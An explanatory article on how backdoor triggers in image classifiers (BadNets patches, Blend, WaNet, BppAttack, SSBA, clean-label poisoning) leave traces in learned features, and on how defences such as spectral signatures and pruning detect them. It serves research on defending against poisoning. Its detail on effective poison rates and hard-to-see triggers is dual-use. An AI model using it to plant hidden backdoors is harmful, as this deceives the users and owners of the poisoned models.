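# Why backdoor triggers leave traces in learned features, and whether those traces expose hidden triggers

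## What is a backdoor trigger, and what counts as a trace?

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern or change, called the trigger. When the trigger is present, the model gives an output that the attacker chose in advance, but otherwise it works as its owner expects. Some researchers call a backdoor a trojan. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label from a fixed list.

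Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early demonstration in *BadNets*. They trained a detector for US traffic signs on data that included images of stop signs with a small sticker, labelled as speed-limit signs. When they photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On ordinary pictures, the network with the yellow-square backdoor averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for one trained without a backdoor, so a buyer who tested it on such pictures would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

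*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes backdoors from two attacks they are easily confused with. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters, usually with a separate calculation for each picture, to exploit a weakness in a model that nobody has tampered with. Conventional data poisoning corrupts the training data to make the model perform worse overall. A backdoor attacker keeps the model's overall performance intact and adds a second, secret task. The model has to store that task somewhere, which is why it makes sense to look for traces.

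### A classifier and its poisoned training set

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including cars and cats, with 5,000 training images per class. A neural network that classifies them is a stack of layers. Each layer except the last computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. The last layer computes only weighted sums, one for each class.

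It helps to cut the network in two just before that last layer. Everything up to the cut is a feature extractor, which turns an image x into a list of numbers called its representation, φ(x). In the digit classifier that Gu and colleagues attacked, this list had 512 entries. (A representation can come from any layer, but researchers usually take this one.) Everything after the cut is a linear layer, which computes a score for each class:

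score of class c = w_c · φ(x) + b_c

Here w_c is a list of weights for the class, b_c is a constant, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The class with the highest score becomes the label. The linear layer receives only φ(x), not the picture.

Training adjusts a network's weights to make its predictions match the labels in the training data, whether or not those labels are true. Suppose an attacker copies 500 car pictures, puts a small white square in the corner of each copy, labels the copies "cat" and adds them to the training set. "Cat" is the target class, the label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. The training set now contains 5,000 unmarked cars labeled "car", 5,000 correctly labeled cats, and 500 marked cars labeled "cat". Because the square distinguishes the marked cars from the unmarked ones, training tends to build an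 internal feature for it.

### Attack success rate and poison rate

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label. Definitions differ on whether to count inputs that already belong to the target class, which matters when the rate is low. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) excludes them, but the formula in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does not. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images are cats, so if the target label is "cat", a model with no backdoor that recognises marked cats as cats would score near 10% by the survey's formula and near zero by that of Turner and colleagues.

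The poison rate is the share of the whole training set that the attacker tampered with. In the car example it is 500 out of 50,500, just under 1%. The share within the target class, written ε, is much larger: 500 of the 5,500 images with the label "cat", or about 9%. In general, adding m poisoned images to n honest ones of the target class gives

ε = m / (n + m)

Papers tend to report the poisoned share of the whole dataset, which can mislead. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten attacks, mostly at poison rates of 5% and 0.3%. On CIFAR-10, the lower rate means only 150 poisoned images out of 50,000, but all 150 carry the target label, so they make up about 3% of the target class. At the 5% rate, roughly a third of the images with the target label are poisoned. For a defender who examines the training data one class at a time, the relevant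 figure is ε, the poisoned share of the target class, and the poison rate is a poor guide to how hard the job is. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), a systematic study of trigger design, uses ε differently, for the poisoned share of the whole training set.

A backdoor attack can work with very few poisoned examples. Turner and colleagues repeated the original patch attack on CIFAR-10 and found it very effective with about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, needed around 50 poisoned images among about 600,000 face photographs to exceed a 90% success rate.

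### What the triggers look like

A patch trigger is a visible mark confined to one small region of the image, such as the white square in the car example or the Post-it note. Gu and colleagues also used a single bright pixel in the corner of a handwritten digit, and attacks of this kind are usually named after their paper, BadNets. The other triggers relevant here cover the whole image.

- Blend, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a second picture faintly into the first. Each pixel becomes (1 − λ) times the original plus λ times the second picture, with λ small. A cartoon cat laid over a photograph in this way shows through like a ghost.
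- WaNet, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bends the image slightly, as if someone had printed it on a rubber sheet and tugged at a few points. It adds no new content and only moves what is already there. The attacker fixes one pattern of tugs and uses it on every picture.
- BppAttack, from Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, reduces the colour depth. By default it keeps 5 bits per colour channel, so a picture stored with the usual 256 shades of red, green and blue is left with 32 of each. Rounding to the nearest remaining shade moves a value by about 4 at most on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack then spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, a technique called dithering, so that smooth areas do not break into bands.
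- SSBA, also called ISSBA, comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*. A separate neural network hides a short string of text in each picture as faint noise. The noise is different for every picture, so poisoned images share no common mark that a defender could find by comparing them.

A hidden trigger is one that people are unlikely to notice. To test which triggers people notice, Wang and colleagues mixed 25 traffic-sign pictures with an altered copy of each and showed them to 40 people. The viewers mistook 4.2% of the patched pictures for genuine ones, 2.3% of the blended, 42.0% of the WaNet and 50.7% of the BppAttack pictures, so they did no better than guessing on BppAttack. In an earlier test of the same kind, Nguyen and Tran found a rate of 38.6% for WaNet.

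Li and colleagues class Blend as an invisible attack, but viewers in both tests caught nearly every blended picture. How visible the trigger is presumably depends largely on λ and on whether viewers are looking for it. It seems safest to treat Blend as a trigger that is spread out but not well hidden, and to keep "hidden" for WaNet, BppAttack and SSBA.

The attacks differ in how the model is trained as well as in how the trigger looks. In WaNet and BppAttack, the attacker runs the training and adds special steps to it, while a basic patch attack, Blend and SSBA need only poisoned images in someone else's dataset. If a warp leaves a different trace from a patch, the difference could come from the training procedure or from the trigger itself.

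Clean-label poisoning describes how the poisoned images are labelled, and an attacker can combine it with different triggers. In the car example, anyone looking through the "cat" images would find 500 cars. A clean-label attacker avoids this by altering only real cats and leaving their labels correct. Just stamping a mark on them rarely works well, because a network can learn to recognise cats without relying on the mark. When Turner and colleagues tried this with each CIFAR-10 class as the target, only one of the ten passed 50% success, even with a quarter of the class marked. The attack worked when they first distorted the images enough to make them hard for a network to classify, but not enough to make the labels look wrong.

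A clean-label attacker alters target-class images that are already in the dataset, so on CIFAR-10 ε is exactly ten times the poison rate. For example, 300 tampered images are 0.6% of the dataset and 6% of the class. On CIFAR-100, each class is only 1% of the data, so a clean-label poison rate of 5% is impossible. Tajalli and colleagues used a rate of 0.7%, which means tampering with 70% of the target class.

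### Three places to look

The word "trace" comes from Tran, Li and Mądry's *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). They found that poisoned examples tend to leave a detectable statistical mark in the representations a network learns. Tajalli and colleagues use "footprint" instead and distinguish three places where one can occur.

A backdoor can leave traces in the input, the representations and the weights. In the input, the trace is the difference between a picture and its triggered copy. In the representations φ(x), triggered pictures may sit apart from clean ones. In the weights, training may have made some parts of the network unusually sensitive to the trigger or given them unusual influence over the output. The same backdoor can leave a faint trace in one place and a strong trace in another. BppAttack, for example, barely changes the pixels, but it may still change φ(x) a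 lot.

Researchers also use the word "salient" in two different senses. In one, it describes the regions of an input that most influenced the output. A saliency map shows these regions in the hottest colours of a heatmap laid over the input. Grad-CAM, the method Abad and colleagues use, computes this map from the gradients of a class score with respect to the activations of a layer inside the network, but the map still shows where in the image the evidence lay. For a car marked with a white square, the map should ideally have a hot spot over the square. For a warp, it is less clear what the map should show, because the trigger has no particular location.

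A salient internal feature is a neuron, a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter across the image) or a direction inside the model that responds unusually strongly or has an unusually large effect on the output. For example, in a late layer of a traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was present. A feature like this can be prominent inside the network even if no region of the picture stands out on a heatmap.

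### Moving an image is not the same as setting it apart

Two quantities describe a trace in the representations. The trigger shift, d, is the change in one input's representation when the trigger is added. For the car, d is φ of the marked car minus φ of the same car unmarked. The backdoor direction is the average of these shifts over many images at a given layer. It is a useful summary only if the shifts point in roughly the same direction.

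A working trigger has to produce a shift. The linear layer depends on φ(x) and nothing else, so if d were zero the marked car would get exactly the scores of the plain car and the label "car". For "cat" to overtake "car", the shift must be large enough, in the right direction, to close the gap between the two scores:

(w_cat − w_car) · d > score of "car" − score of "cat"

with both scores on the right taken before the trigger goes on.

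Separation measures how far the group of poisoned images lies from the group of clean images of the target class. Δ is the difference between the two groups' mean representations, and it can be large, small or zero even when the trigger works.

A hypothetical network represents each image as just two numbers, which are also its car score and cat score, and predicts the class with the higher score. Clean images of cars have representations near (4, 0), and clean images of cats have representations near (0, 4).

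Suppose first that the trigger adds 8 to the cat number and leaves the car number alone, so d = (0, 8). Marked cars land around (4, 8). Since 8 is greater than 4, the network labels them "cat" and the backdoor works. Real cats are still around (0, 4), so Δ is (4, 4), which has length about 5.7. A plot of all the images labeled "cat" would show two clouds of points.

If the trigger instead subtracts 4 from the car number and adds 4 to the cat number, then d = (−4, 4), and marked cars land around (0, 4), on top of the real cats. This backdoor works too, and its shift is also about 5.7 long, but Δ is zero and the plot shows a single cloud.

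The general relation is short:

Δ = (mean of the cars before marking − mean of the honest cats) + average d

The means for cars and cats start out some distance apart. If the cars' average shift exactly cancels that distance, the two means coincide, however far each car has moved.

Comparing means can miss a difference between two groups, because they may have the same centre but different shapes. A common alternative is the silhouette score. For each point, a is the average distance to the other members of its own group, b is the average distance to the members of the other group, and the score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. The average score over all points is near 1 when the groups are well separated and near 0 when they are mixed. If the clouds in the sketch are round, with a standard deviation of 1, the trigger that leaves two clouds gives a score of about 0.7, and the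 trigger that leaves one cloud gives a score of about 0.

Computing d requires the trigger itself, and computing Δ or the silhouette score requires a list of the training examples the attacker poisoned. Of the measures that Tajalli and colleagues use, only one, which they calculate from the weights alone, requires neither. A defender facing an unknown backdoor has neither the trigger nor the list. They can plot a few thousand examples labelled "cat", but they don't know which ones are cars.

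## Why does a network build an internal feature for the trigger?

A network builds a feature for the trigger because doing so is the easiest way to fit the poisoned labels. In the car example, car-like features appear in 5,500 training images, of which 5,000 are labeled "car" and 500 are labeled "cat". The white square appears in 500 images, all labeled "cat", so the rule that a square means "cat" has no exceptions in the training set.

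This works only if ordinary images lack the trigger. Before using bright pixels in the bottom right corner as a trigger for their digit classifier, Gu and colleagues verified that this corner is always dark in ordinary images.

### The gradient on the mark

Logistic regression, one of the simplest trainable classifiers, shows what training does with these labels. Suppose the classifier receives three yes-or-no inputs for each picture: whether it has car-like features, whether it has cat-like features, and whether it has the mark. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results to get a score z, and converts z into a probability of "cat", p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The loss on a picture is a number that is large when the classifier gives a low probability to the picture's label. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that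 reduces the total loss. For logistic regression, the change in a feature's weight is proportional to

sum of (y − p) over all images that have the feature

where y is 1 if the label is "cat" and 0 if it is "car".

Only the 500 poisoned images have the mark, and y is 1 for all of them, so the push on the mark's weight is the sum of 500 terms of the form (1 − p). Every term is positive because p is always below 1, so each training step increases the weight. The push shrinks only as the classifier fits the poisoned examples and p approaches 1.

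The weight on car-like features gets pushes in both directions:

500 × (1 − p for marked cars) − 5,000 × (p for unmarked cars)

At the start all weights are zero and p is 0.5 for every image. The push on the car weight is 250 − 2,500 = −2,250, towards "car", and the push on the mark's weight is +250. The classifier soon gets better at recognising cars, including the marked ones. When it gives marked cars only a 10% probability of "cat", the push on the mark's weight has grown to 500 × 0.9 = 450. At about the same point, it gives unmarked cars a probability of about 9%, so the two terms for the car weight nearly cancel, because 5,000 × 0.09 is also 450. Further progress then depends on the mark. Learning to recognise cars therefore strengthens the push to use the trigger, at least until the mark's weight is large enough to outweigh the evidence for a car.

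This calculation explains the direction of learning but not its speed. In the toy classifier, the car weight initially changes nine times as fast as the mark's weight, but real networks often fit the poisoned images first, probably because the toy classifier starts with "car-like features" already built. A real network has to build them from wheels, windows and outlines that vary between photographs, while the white square is always the same.

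If the gradient argument is right, a backdoor should not require a deep network. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports this result for two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Attack success was between 96.7% and 100% for every classifier and poison rate in the study, including a linear support vector machine, which has no hidden layers. At 20% poisoning on Fashion-MNIST, the linear classifier lost 3.3 percentage points of accuracy on clean images, and the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time.

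### From a weight to a learned feature

A deep network has no ready-made input for the mark, so its earlier layers have to compute a feature for it. The gradient reaches those layers through the representation φ(x). With two classes, the gradient from each marked car pushes that car's representation in the direction w_cat − w_car with strength 1 − p, and the gradient from each unmarked car pushes its representation in the opposite direction with strength p. The same layers process both kinds of picture, and the mark is the only consistent difference between them, so a weight change that makes φ respond to the mark can move both kinds of representation in the directions the gradient favors.

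Attack success rates are measured on test images the network has never seen, so a high rate is evidence that the network learned something about the mark. If it had only memorised the 500 poisoned pictures one by one, it would still fit the training labels, but the trigger would have no effect on a new picture of a car.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked out this process exactly for a very small model. The model adds a single non-linear unit to a linear classifier:

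f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

The unit measures how far the input extends along a direction u and squares the result, which is then weighted by β. In the model, clean data form two bell-shaped clouds of points, one per class. Training on these data alone gives β = 0, so the unit is off. When the attacker shifts a fraction π of one class by a trigger of strength α and flips the labels of the shifted points, β becomes non-zero, and the network assigns inputs that extend far along u to the target class. The size of β also depends on how well u lines up with the trigger, and β stays at zero if the two are at right angles.

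When a network can learn a feature for the trigger, an attacker can poison fewer examples without having to strengthen the trigger as much. If the model's internal features stay frozen during training, the trigger strength the attack needs scales as π^(−1/2), where π is the fraction of examples poisoned, so poisoning a hundredth as many examples requires a trigger ten times as strong. If a unit can adapt to the trigger, the exponent is −1/4, and the same cut requires a trigger only about three times as strong. In both cases, the poison leaves clean accuracy unchanged to first order in π.

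The main result assumes that u already points in the ideal direction for detecting the trigger, which nearly assumes what we want to explain. However, when Seddik and Seddik trained u by gradient descent along with everything else, its overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum. They also compared a neural network trained with nearly frozen features to the same network trained normally. The normally trained network needed a weaker trigger at every poison rate, on simulated data and three image datasets.

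Researchers call an easy cue that predicts the training labels a shortcut (*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). The white square is a shortcut that somebody planted on purpose. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies shortcuts in general, using a network with one hidden layer whose inputs are all +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two inputs differ, so neither is informative alone. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in almost every example. The paper proves that the network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast, which then hinders it from learning the real rule. Even with enough data to learn that rule without the shortcut, the network misclassifies nearly every example in which the third input disagrees with the label.

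The analogy with backdoors is imperfect. The shortcut in the proof is available in every example and right in nearly all of them, but the white square appears in only 1% of the training set, so the network still has to learn to recognise cars. LaBonte and Muthukumar also looked at a case where the shortcut fails in a fixed share of examples. They have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns both rules, in separate groups of neurons, and never forgets the shortcut. This case seems closer to a backdoored network, which has to do well at both tasks.

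This process does not depend on the cue being malicious. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other images then skewed the predictions of a model trained on these images towards "cat". They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can induce the label "tennis ball", even though nobody had planted that trigger. They argue that a trigger is another feature of the data, and that no method can tell it apart from natural features without further assumptions. The gradient argument is therefore a reason to expect a trace, but not to expect that it will look different from the traces of hats and tennis balls.

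### How far the trigger has to move an image

A working trigger has to close the gap between two class scores, and this requirement sets a minimum length for the shift d. If the true class s leads the target class t by a margin m on the clean input, the condition for flipping the label is

(w_t − w_s) · d > m

The dot product of two lists of numbers is never larger than the product of their lengths. (The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) Therefore

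length of d > m / length of (w_t − w_s)

If "car" scores 6 higher than "cat" and the weight difference w_t − w_s has length 1.5, the shift must be longer than 6 / 1.5 = 4. A shift of just over 4 is enough only if it points exactly along w_t − w_s. At 60 degrees to that direction, it would have to be twice as long.

The bound holds for any trigger, visible or hidden, and for any training method, because it follows from the shape of the last layer alone. This also makes it weak evidence of anything, since adversarial examples and honest edits that replace the car with a cat must satisfy it too. A shift of length 4 is unremarkable if honest cat pictures typically lie 10 apart in the same space. No such simple formula applies at earlier layers, because later layers can enlarge a small difference, and only experiments can show where in the network the average shift, or backdoor direction, becomes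 visible.

Most importantly, the bound does not determine where the marked car ends up. In the earlier two-number example, the shifts (−4, 4) and (0, 8) both raise the lead of "cat" by exactly 8, but only the first puts marked cars among the real cats. The second shift equals the first plus (4, 4), which has no effect on which class wins but accounts for all of the separation between marked cars and real cats.

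A realistic representation has much more room for such extra parts. With 512 numbers and ten classes, the differences between class scores depend on at most nine directions in the space. The label doesn't constrain the other 503 or more, so training may or may not leave a difference there between marked cars and real cats. Statistical methods such as spectral signatures only work if that difference exists.

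In practice the outcome varies between attacks. In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network through training and plotted it with t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two while trying to keep neighbours together.

| Attack | Poisoned images early in training | Poisoned images by the end |
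|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | A distinct cluster | Still distinct, but divided into sub-clusters |
| Blend | A compact cluster, clearly apart from the target class | A small, detached cluster |
| WaNet | Mixed in with clean images | A loose cluster of their own |
| Label-consistent (the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues) | Scattered among the clean clusters | Merged into the target class |

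The sub-clusters for the patch attack make sense if the trigger shifts the features of every picture in a similar way. Marked cars and marked ships would then move in the same direction but stay as different from each other as before. Distances in a t-SNE plot are unreliable, so the table is better evidence about which images mix than about how far apart the clusters are. The merging in the last row is less surprising because the poisoned training images in that attack are distorted pictures of the target class.

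### Neurons that respond to the trigger

The most direct evidence for a learned trigger feature comes from individual neurons. In the digit classifier of Gu and colleagues, some filters in the first layer appeared only to recognise the trigger. They found no such filters in the first layer of their traffic-sign network, only the three groups of neurons near the end. They suggest that the network may have to build its sticker detector over several layers because a sticker on a road sign appears at many sizes and angles, unlike a single pixel that is always in the same corner.

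A neuron can respond to the trigger without causing the wrong label, so they also intervened on the neurons. They multiplied the input weights of the three groups by a factor k, then retrained the later layers on clean pictures only, to recognise Swedish signs instead of American ones. The retrained network labelled 61.6% of triggered signs correctly without the boost, 45.1% with k = 20, and 30.8% with k = 100. This is good evidence that the neurons contribute to the backdoor. But accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% without the boost to 59.4% at k = 100. Boosting neurons that were completely inactive on clean pictures should not have affected that accuracy, so these neurons were probably not pure trigger detectors.

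Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, tried the opposite intervention and removed neurons. They tested three backdoored networks, which recognized faces (triggered by a pair of sunglasses), spoken digits (triggered by a noise pattern) and traffic signs. For each network, they measured the average activity of neurons in the last convolutional layer on clean inputs, then deleted those neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs had dropped by more than 4%. Attack success fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

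Much of each backdoor therefore depended on neurons that clean inputs hardly used. Many other neurons were even less active, responding to neither clean nor triggered inputs. These were pruned first, so the attack survived until between 68% and 82% of the layer was gone. The 35% attack success rate that remained for traffic signs suggests that part of that backdoor used the same neurons as the normal task.

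An attacker can create this sharing on purpose. In the same paper, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg designed an attack that evades this kind of pruning by concentrating the clean and backdoor behaviour on the same neurons. The trigger must still shift φ(x) as a whole in such a network, so a trigger feature exists in that sense, but it can be a direction spread over many neurons that all have other uses.

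### Networks usually learn the trigger quickly

If the trigger is an easier cue than the content of the picture, the loss on poisoned examples should fall faster than the loss on clean ones. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* with nine attacks, each poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10. The loss on poisoned examples fell faster every time. For six attacks, it was almost zero after two passes through the training data. The other three were SIG, a clean-label attack that adds a faint wave pattern, and FC and LBA, which work on the network's internal features. The loss on poisoned examples also tended to fall faster for more effective attacks.

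That last pattern is partly due to selection, because attackers keep the triggers that networks learn easily and discard the others. Li, Koren and colleagues acknowledge this when they call easy learning a basic requirement of the attack. The poison rate was also high, at 10% of CIFAR-10. When an attack relabels its images, that rate means around half of the images with the target label are poisoned. Li, Koren and colleagues found that the loss drops faster at higher poison rates.

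The low loss on the poisoned pictures comes from the trigger, not from the pictures being easy to classify. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean CIFAR-10 images and used it to score a training set that included 100 mislabelled, marked pictures. The classifier had not been trained on the mark, and it gave the poisoned pictures unusually *high* losses. About 20 of the 100 were among the 300 images with the highest losses.

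Later work mostly supports the finding on speed, with qualifications. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists several defences that extend the idea of isolating low-loss examples early in training. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a shallow side branch to the network to capture the trigger. At random initialisation, the gradients reaching the shallow and deep branches were about equal in size for both poisoned and clean images, so the side branch had no initial advantage. The paper argues that the side branch captures the backdoor because a simple branch is more sensitive to simple patterns.

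Learning speed is less useful for picking out individual examples. Li, Koren and colleagues noted that their loss curves are averages, which hide some poisoned examples that keep a high loss, and that after about 20 epochs many clean examples have a low loss too. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) found that some clean examples finish training with losses similar to those of poisoned ones, although most low-loss examples were poisoned. Its method therefore repeats the selection, training again on the low-loss half and deliberately raising the loss on the rest.

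WaNet may be a harder case. It was not among the nine attacks of 2021, and in the plots of Liu, Zhang and colleagues, its poisoned images were still mixed with clean ones early in training. If a trigger's images take longer to form a cluster, the network presumably also takes longer to learn the trigger, so a defence that examines only the first few epochs would be weakest against a warping trigger like WaNet's.

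### Clean-label poisoning

The gradient argument also explains why stamping a mark on correctly labelled images tends to fail. Suppose the attacker marks 500 real cats and keeps the label "cat". The push on the mark's weight is still the sum of (1 − p) over those images, and it still starts at 250. But the network can now learn to predict "cat" from the features of the cats themselves. Once it recognises the marked cats with 99% confidence, the push has shrunk to 500 × 0.01 = 5, whereas in the original attack, learning to recognise cars increased the push from 250 to 450.

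The distortions that Turner and colleagues added restore the pressure to learn the mark, because they keep p low without it. With only 75 distorted images, the attack exceeded 50% success on half of the CIFAR-10 classes. They also tracked 300 poisoned car images through training, and the loss on these was similar to or lower than the loss on clean images. When they removed the mark from the same images, the loss stayed high throughout. The network was evidently relying on the mark and had learned little from the rest of the picture.

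Their other experiments fit this account well:

- A little random noise on the poisoned images generally helped the attack, but a lot of noise ruined it. Turner and colleagues suggest that the network then learns to trust the mark only when the picture contains nothing else of interest, and a test image of a clear, undistorted car does not meet that condition.
- Randomly flipping and cropping the training images made a mark in one corner almost useless, because it no longer appeared consistently. A mark in all four corners survived, and the attack even became stronger. They conjecture that the random changes make the honest task harder.
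- When they poisoned every image of the target class, the network got unmarked images of that class wrong. The shortcut had replaced the real feature entirely.

*Checkerboard* (2026) describes the difficulty of clean-label attacks as a competition between the trigger and the normal features of the target class. Its attack uses a fixed pattern given by a formula, not optimised for any particular dataset, and the paper presents it as effective with few poisoned images. Clean labels therefore weaken the pressure to learn a trigger but do not remove it, and a well-chosen pattern can compensate.

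### Learning without labels

Contrastive learning differs more, because it trains the feature extractor without any labels. A typical version makes two randomly altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the network to give the two copies similar representations and different pictures different ones. Somebody later adds a classifier on top, using a smaller set of labelled examples. An attacker usually marks some pictures of the target class and relies on the network to associate the mark with their other content. The gradient argument above does not apply, because there is no false label that the mark could help the network predict.

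Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) compared contrastive training with ordinary supervised training in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*. For most of the comparison, they used the same kinds of trigger for both and put them only on target-class images, so the main difference was the training method. Under supervised training, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. Under contrastive training, it fell at about the same pace on both. They then poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with a trigger that alters the image's frequency content, and used the isolation step of Anti-Backdoor Learning to flag 1% of the images. The flagged images included 92.8% of the poisoned ones after supervised training and 2.4% after contrastive training.

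Some signal remained in the loss. When the method flagged 5% of the images, it found 39.6% of the poison in the contrastive case, about eight times what random flagging would find. Li, Pang and colleagues attribute this rise mainly to the low poison rate. The method is far too imprecise for cleaning a dataset, but the result suggests that some difference in learning speed remained.

The representations also differed. For each clean image of the target class, Li, Pang and colleagues found the nearest neighbours in a pool containing equal numbers of poisoned images and of clean images from every class. After supervised training, poisoned images were no more common among the neighbours than images of an unrelated class, but after contrastive training they were much more common. With one contrastive method on CIFAR-100, about 31% of the neighbours were poisoned, roughly as many as came from the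 target class itself. The researchers call this entanglement. The pruning results were consistent with it. Removing about 240 neurons eliminated the supervised backdoor with an acceptable loss of accuracy, while in the contrastive networks pruning reduced attack success and clean accuracy together.

Entanglement is the clearest real case of a shift without separation. If the classifier on top is linear, the lower bound on d still holds, so a marked car must move far enough to change its label, but it ends up among clean images of the target class. Li, Pang and colleagues attribute entanglement to what the network must learn from each poisoned picture. In supervised training, the network can predict the label from the mark alone, whereas in contrastive training it must learn the mark and the cat together, because only the cat connects the marked pictures to the rest of the class. Consistent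 with this, supervised attacks stayed near 100% success as the trigger got stronger, but contrastive attacks peaked and then declined as the mark overwhelmed the rest of the picture.

The supervised results in this comparison also suggest that correct labels alone do not determine whether the poisoned images in a clean-label attack stand apart. Li, Pang and colleagues added a trigger to correctly labelled images and got well-separated clusters, whereas Liu, Zhang and colleagues saw label-consistent poison merge into the target class. The two attacks used different triggers, and only the second distorted the images to make them hard to classify.

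Contrastive learning does not guarantee entanglement either. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) reports that ordinary triggers often fail to bring marked inputs close to the target class, which limits how well such attacks work. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) studied CLIP, which learns by matching pictures with their captions. Even with 10% of the data poisoned, methods that look for unusual local neighbourhoods among the representations could still identify poisoned examples, provided the neighbourhoods were large enough. One plausible reason is that a caption can act as a label. When an attacker pairs marked pictures with a false caption, only the mark can explain that caption, so the gradient argument applies again.

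## When can statistics pick out the poisoned examples?

A defender who has the training set but doesn't know the trigger can search for the poisoned images as a group. If the network represents the marked cars differently from the real cats, a statistic can pick them out. How well this works depends on the difference Δ between the two groups' mean representations, how much the representations of the real cats vary, and the poisoned share ε of the class.

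### The spectral test

The best-known method comes from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, then takes each class in turn:

1. Compute φ(x) for every image with that label, and subtract the mean representation of the class.
2. Find the direction v, of length 1, along which these centred representations are most spread out. In the language of linear algebra, v is the top singular vector of the matrix that has one centred representation per row.
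3. Score each image by (v · (φ(x) − class mean))², its squared distance from the class mean along v.
4. Remove the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the attacker could have added.
5. Once every class is done, retrain from scratch on what is left.

For step 4, the defender needs an upper bound on the number of poisoned images. With a bound of 250 on CIFAR-10, the method discards 375 images from each of the ten classes, so it removes at least 3,500 clean images even if it catches every poisoned one.

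The earlier two-number sketch illustrates the test. Cats lie around (0, 4) and marked cars around (4, 8), each in a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1. With 500 cars among 5,500 images, v points along the line between the two clouds. The average score is about 27 for the cars and 1.3 for the cats. If the trigger instead moves the cars into the same cloud as the cats, both groups have the same average score and the test cannot distinguish them.

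### What the poison adds to the covariance

If a set of points has covariance matrix Σ, its variance along a unit vector u is uᵀΣu. Σ_D is the covariance matrix of the honest images, Σ_W is that of the poisoned images, and |Δ| is the length of Δ.

The mean of the whole class lies on the line between the two group means, at a distance of ε|Δ| from the honest mean and (1 − ε)|Δ| from the poisoned mean. Each group therefore has an offset from the class mean in addition to its own internal variation. The honest images are a share 1 − ε of the class and the poisoned images a share ε, so the offsets contribute

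(1 − ε)ε²ΔΔᵀ + ε(1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ = ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

and the covariance of the whole class is

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds ε(1 − ε)(u · Δ)² to the variance along u. This is zero when u is perpendicular to Δ and largest, at ε(1 − ε)|Δ|², when u points along Δ. If it is large compared with the ordinary variation of the class, the direction of greatest variance turns towards Δ, and the poisoned images get high scores.

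Tran, Li and Mądry turn this into a sufficient condition. Suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and that ε is below one half. The test works if

|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Under this condition, the variance along Δ is at least 6(1 − ε)σ², which is more than 3σ². Variation within the groups contributes at most σ² in any direction, so the top direction v must align with Δ closely enough that the two means are at least 2σ/√ε apart along v. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, at most a share ε of either group lies further than σ/√ε from its own mean along v. The remaining examples in the two groups therefore don't overlap along v.

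| Poisoned share ε | Squared length of Δ that suffices | Length of Δ that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60σ² | 7.7σ |
| 0.05 | 120σ² | 11.0σ |
| 0.03 | 200σ² | 14.1σ |

The last row is roughly the situation on CIFAR-10 at the lower poison rate of Tajalli and colleagues.

The score measures distance from the class mean, not position along v. The poisoned mean is further from the class mean than the honest mean is, but only by (1 − 2ε) times the gap between the poisoned and honest means. The published proof omits this factor. The omission hardly matters at ε = 0.05, but at ε = 0.5 the factor is zero, and the two groups get similar scores however far apart they are.

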